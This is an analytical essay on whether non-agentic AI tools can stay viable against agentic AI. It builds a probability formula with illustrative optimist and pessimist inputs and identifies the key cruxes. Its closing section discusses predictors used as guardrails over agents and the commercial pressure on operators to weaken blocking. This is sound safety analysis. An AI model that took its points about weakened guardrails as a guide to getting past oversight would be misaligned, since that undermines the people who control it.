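Non-agentic AI is viable if it stays non-agentic (k) and either the premium is small (s), or the premium is large but tools are good enough (t), the limit holds (c) and rivals comply (r). If each letter stands for the chance that its condition is met, the chance that non-agentic AI is viable is V = k · [s + (1 − s) · t · c · r].

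These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose an optimist has k = 0.8, s = 0.5, t = 0.8, c = 0.5 and r = 0.6. If the premium is large, the conditions on tools, the limit and rivals all hold with a 24% chance. This adds 12 points to the 50% chance of a small premium, and multiplying the total of 62% by k gives about 50%. A pessimist with k = 0.4, s = 0.1, t = 0.4, c = 0.1 and r = 0.3 gets about 4%.

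The table shows what happens when one of them adopts a single answer from the other. The last column uses the method for measuring convergence and assumes that both learn the true answer to that question.

| Question | Pessimist (4%) with the optimist's answer | Optimist (50%) with the pessimist's answer | Share of the gap closed by learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small premium (s) | 20% | 25% | 47% |
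| Stays non-agentic (k) | 9% | 25% | 30% |
| Limit holds (c) | 6% | 42% | 12% |
| Rivals comply (r) | 5% | 45% | 6% |
| Tools good enough (t) | 5% | 45% | 5% |

The premium matters most to the pessimist's estimate because if it is small, the tasks, the limit and the rivals are irrelevant. If it is large, all three have to work out, and the pessimist thinks there is only a 1.2% chance of that. Doubling t raises that chance to only 2.4%. Adopting the optimist's answers on all three would bring the pessimist to only 13%, while changing s alone would bring the pessimist to 20%.

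For the optimist, k matters about as much as s. Because k multiplies everything else, halving it lowers the product more when the other factors are high.

Learning the truth about the premium would close almost half the gap, compared with 5% for the best crux in the 2023 study. But that study used events people might observe by 2030, while the table shows the effect of knowing an input to the model with certainty. An experiment on approval rules that pointed to the right answer 80% of the time would close only about 13% of the gap, and people who rejected the formula might not change their views at all.

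### When something else matters more

The premium matters much less to someone who is almost sure that tools will become agents. If k is 0.05, V can't exceed 5% even if agents offer no advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares seem close to this position, so a study showing that requiring human approval puts tools at little disadvantage shouldn't change their conclusion much, but evidence that a predictor remained free of goals as it grew more capable could change it a lot.

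A shared limit can also matter most. Suppose someone expects a large premium but trusts both tools and rivals, with k, t and r all at 0.9, s at 0.1 and c at 0.5. Their result is 42%. Raising c by ten points adds 6.6 points, while raising s by ten adds 5.4. In general, a small increase in c raises the result more than an equal increase in s when t · r · (1 + c − s) is greater than 1. This requires high confidence in both tools and rivals, which few pessimists have.

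A question also stops being a crux once people agree on it. If new evidence led the optimist to lower s to 0.1, the gap would shrink from 45 points to 21. The optimist and pessimist would then have more reason to argue about whether tools stay non-agentic and whether a limit can hold.

### How a large premium affects the other answers

The formula treats the premium as either small or large, but its size affects the other inputs. A large premium lowers c and r, because cheating and being first to deploy become more profitable. It also lowers k, because it gives people more reason to turn a predictor into an agent.

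The optimist's c and r should therefore describe a world with a large premium, because the formula uses them only in that case. Using overall averages instead gives too high a result. For example, an overall c of 0.5 could be an average of 0.8 if the premium is small and 0.2 if it is large, and an overall r of 0.6 could be an average of 0.9 and 0.3. With 0.2 and 0.3 in the formula, the optimist's result falls from 50% to 42%. The premium also becomes a bigger crux, because learning its true size would now close two-thirds of the gap.

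A high value of s is harder to defend over longer periods. If the premium is small today and has a 90% chance of staying small each year, the chance that it stays small for ten years is only 35%. An optimist who points out that little is lost by requiring approval in 2026 still has to explain why that would remain true as agents get faster.

### A different formula could favor the optimist

The model also makes non-agentic AI look worse by listing things that must go right for it. A participant in the 2023 study noticed a similar pattern there. Skeptics tended to multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for extinction, which made extinction look unlikely, while concerned people multiplied the probabilities of the steps needed for survival, which made survival look unlikely.

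An optimist could use the same kind of model to argue the opposite. For agents to displace tools, they might have to become much more productive, win customers' trust, avoid restrictive laws and cost little enough to insure. If each step has a 70% chance given the ones before it, agents have only a 24% chance of displacing tools, which leaves a 76% chance that tools survive without a treaty.

The forum post *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests putting one's own probabilities into another person's model to see what result it gives. That helps when people disagree only about the numbers, but they often disagree about the model's structure. In this debate, a pessimist would say that trust and insurance are weak obstacles, because companies already sell agents without having solved either problem. That seems right for programming, where agents are widely used, but less so for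 surgery.

Someone who can't choose between the two sets of inputs should report a range, from the pessimist's 4% to the optimist's 50%, rather than average the two figures and treat 27% as a measured risk. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, argues that uncertainty about AI comes more from ignorance than from randomness. Its example is a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star can likewise be given only as a range, from 1/6 to 4/6.

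### Guardrails need different conditions

The formula applies when a predictor replaces an agent. A predictor used as a guardrail can succeed even if the premium is large. It has to remain free of goals and catch enough harmful actions to be worth using, and its operators have to keep it on when it blocks something profitable.

The pessimist's k of 0.4 could combine a 50% chance that nobody turns the predictor into an agent with an 80% chance that no goals form inside it. Only the 80% matters for the guardrail, because the original predictor can still check actions if someone runs a copy as an agent elsewhere. If the predictor has a 50% chance of catching enough harm and a 70% chance of staying in use, the guardrail has a 28% chance of succeeding (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7), compared with the 4% chance the same pessimist gives non-agentic AI of replacing agents.

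A large premium increases demand for guardrails because there are more agents to check, but it also tempts a company to raise the threshold for blocking, because the company loses more from each blocked action. A company can still benefit from a guardrail even if its rivals don't use one, because the guardrail protects its own customers and data. But the guardrail can't stop a rival's agent from doing harm elsewhere.
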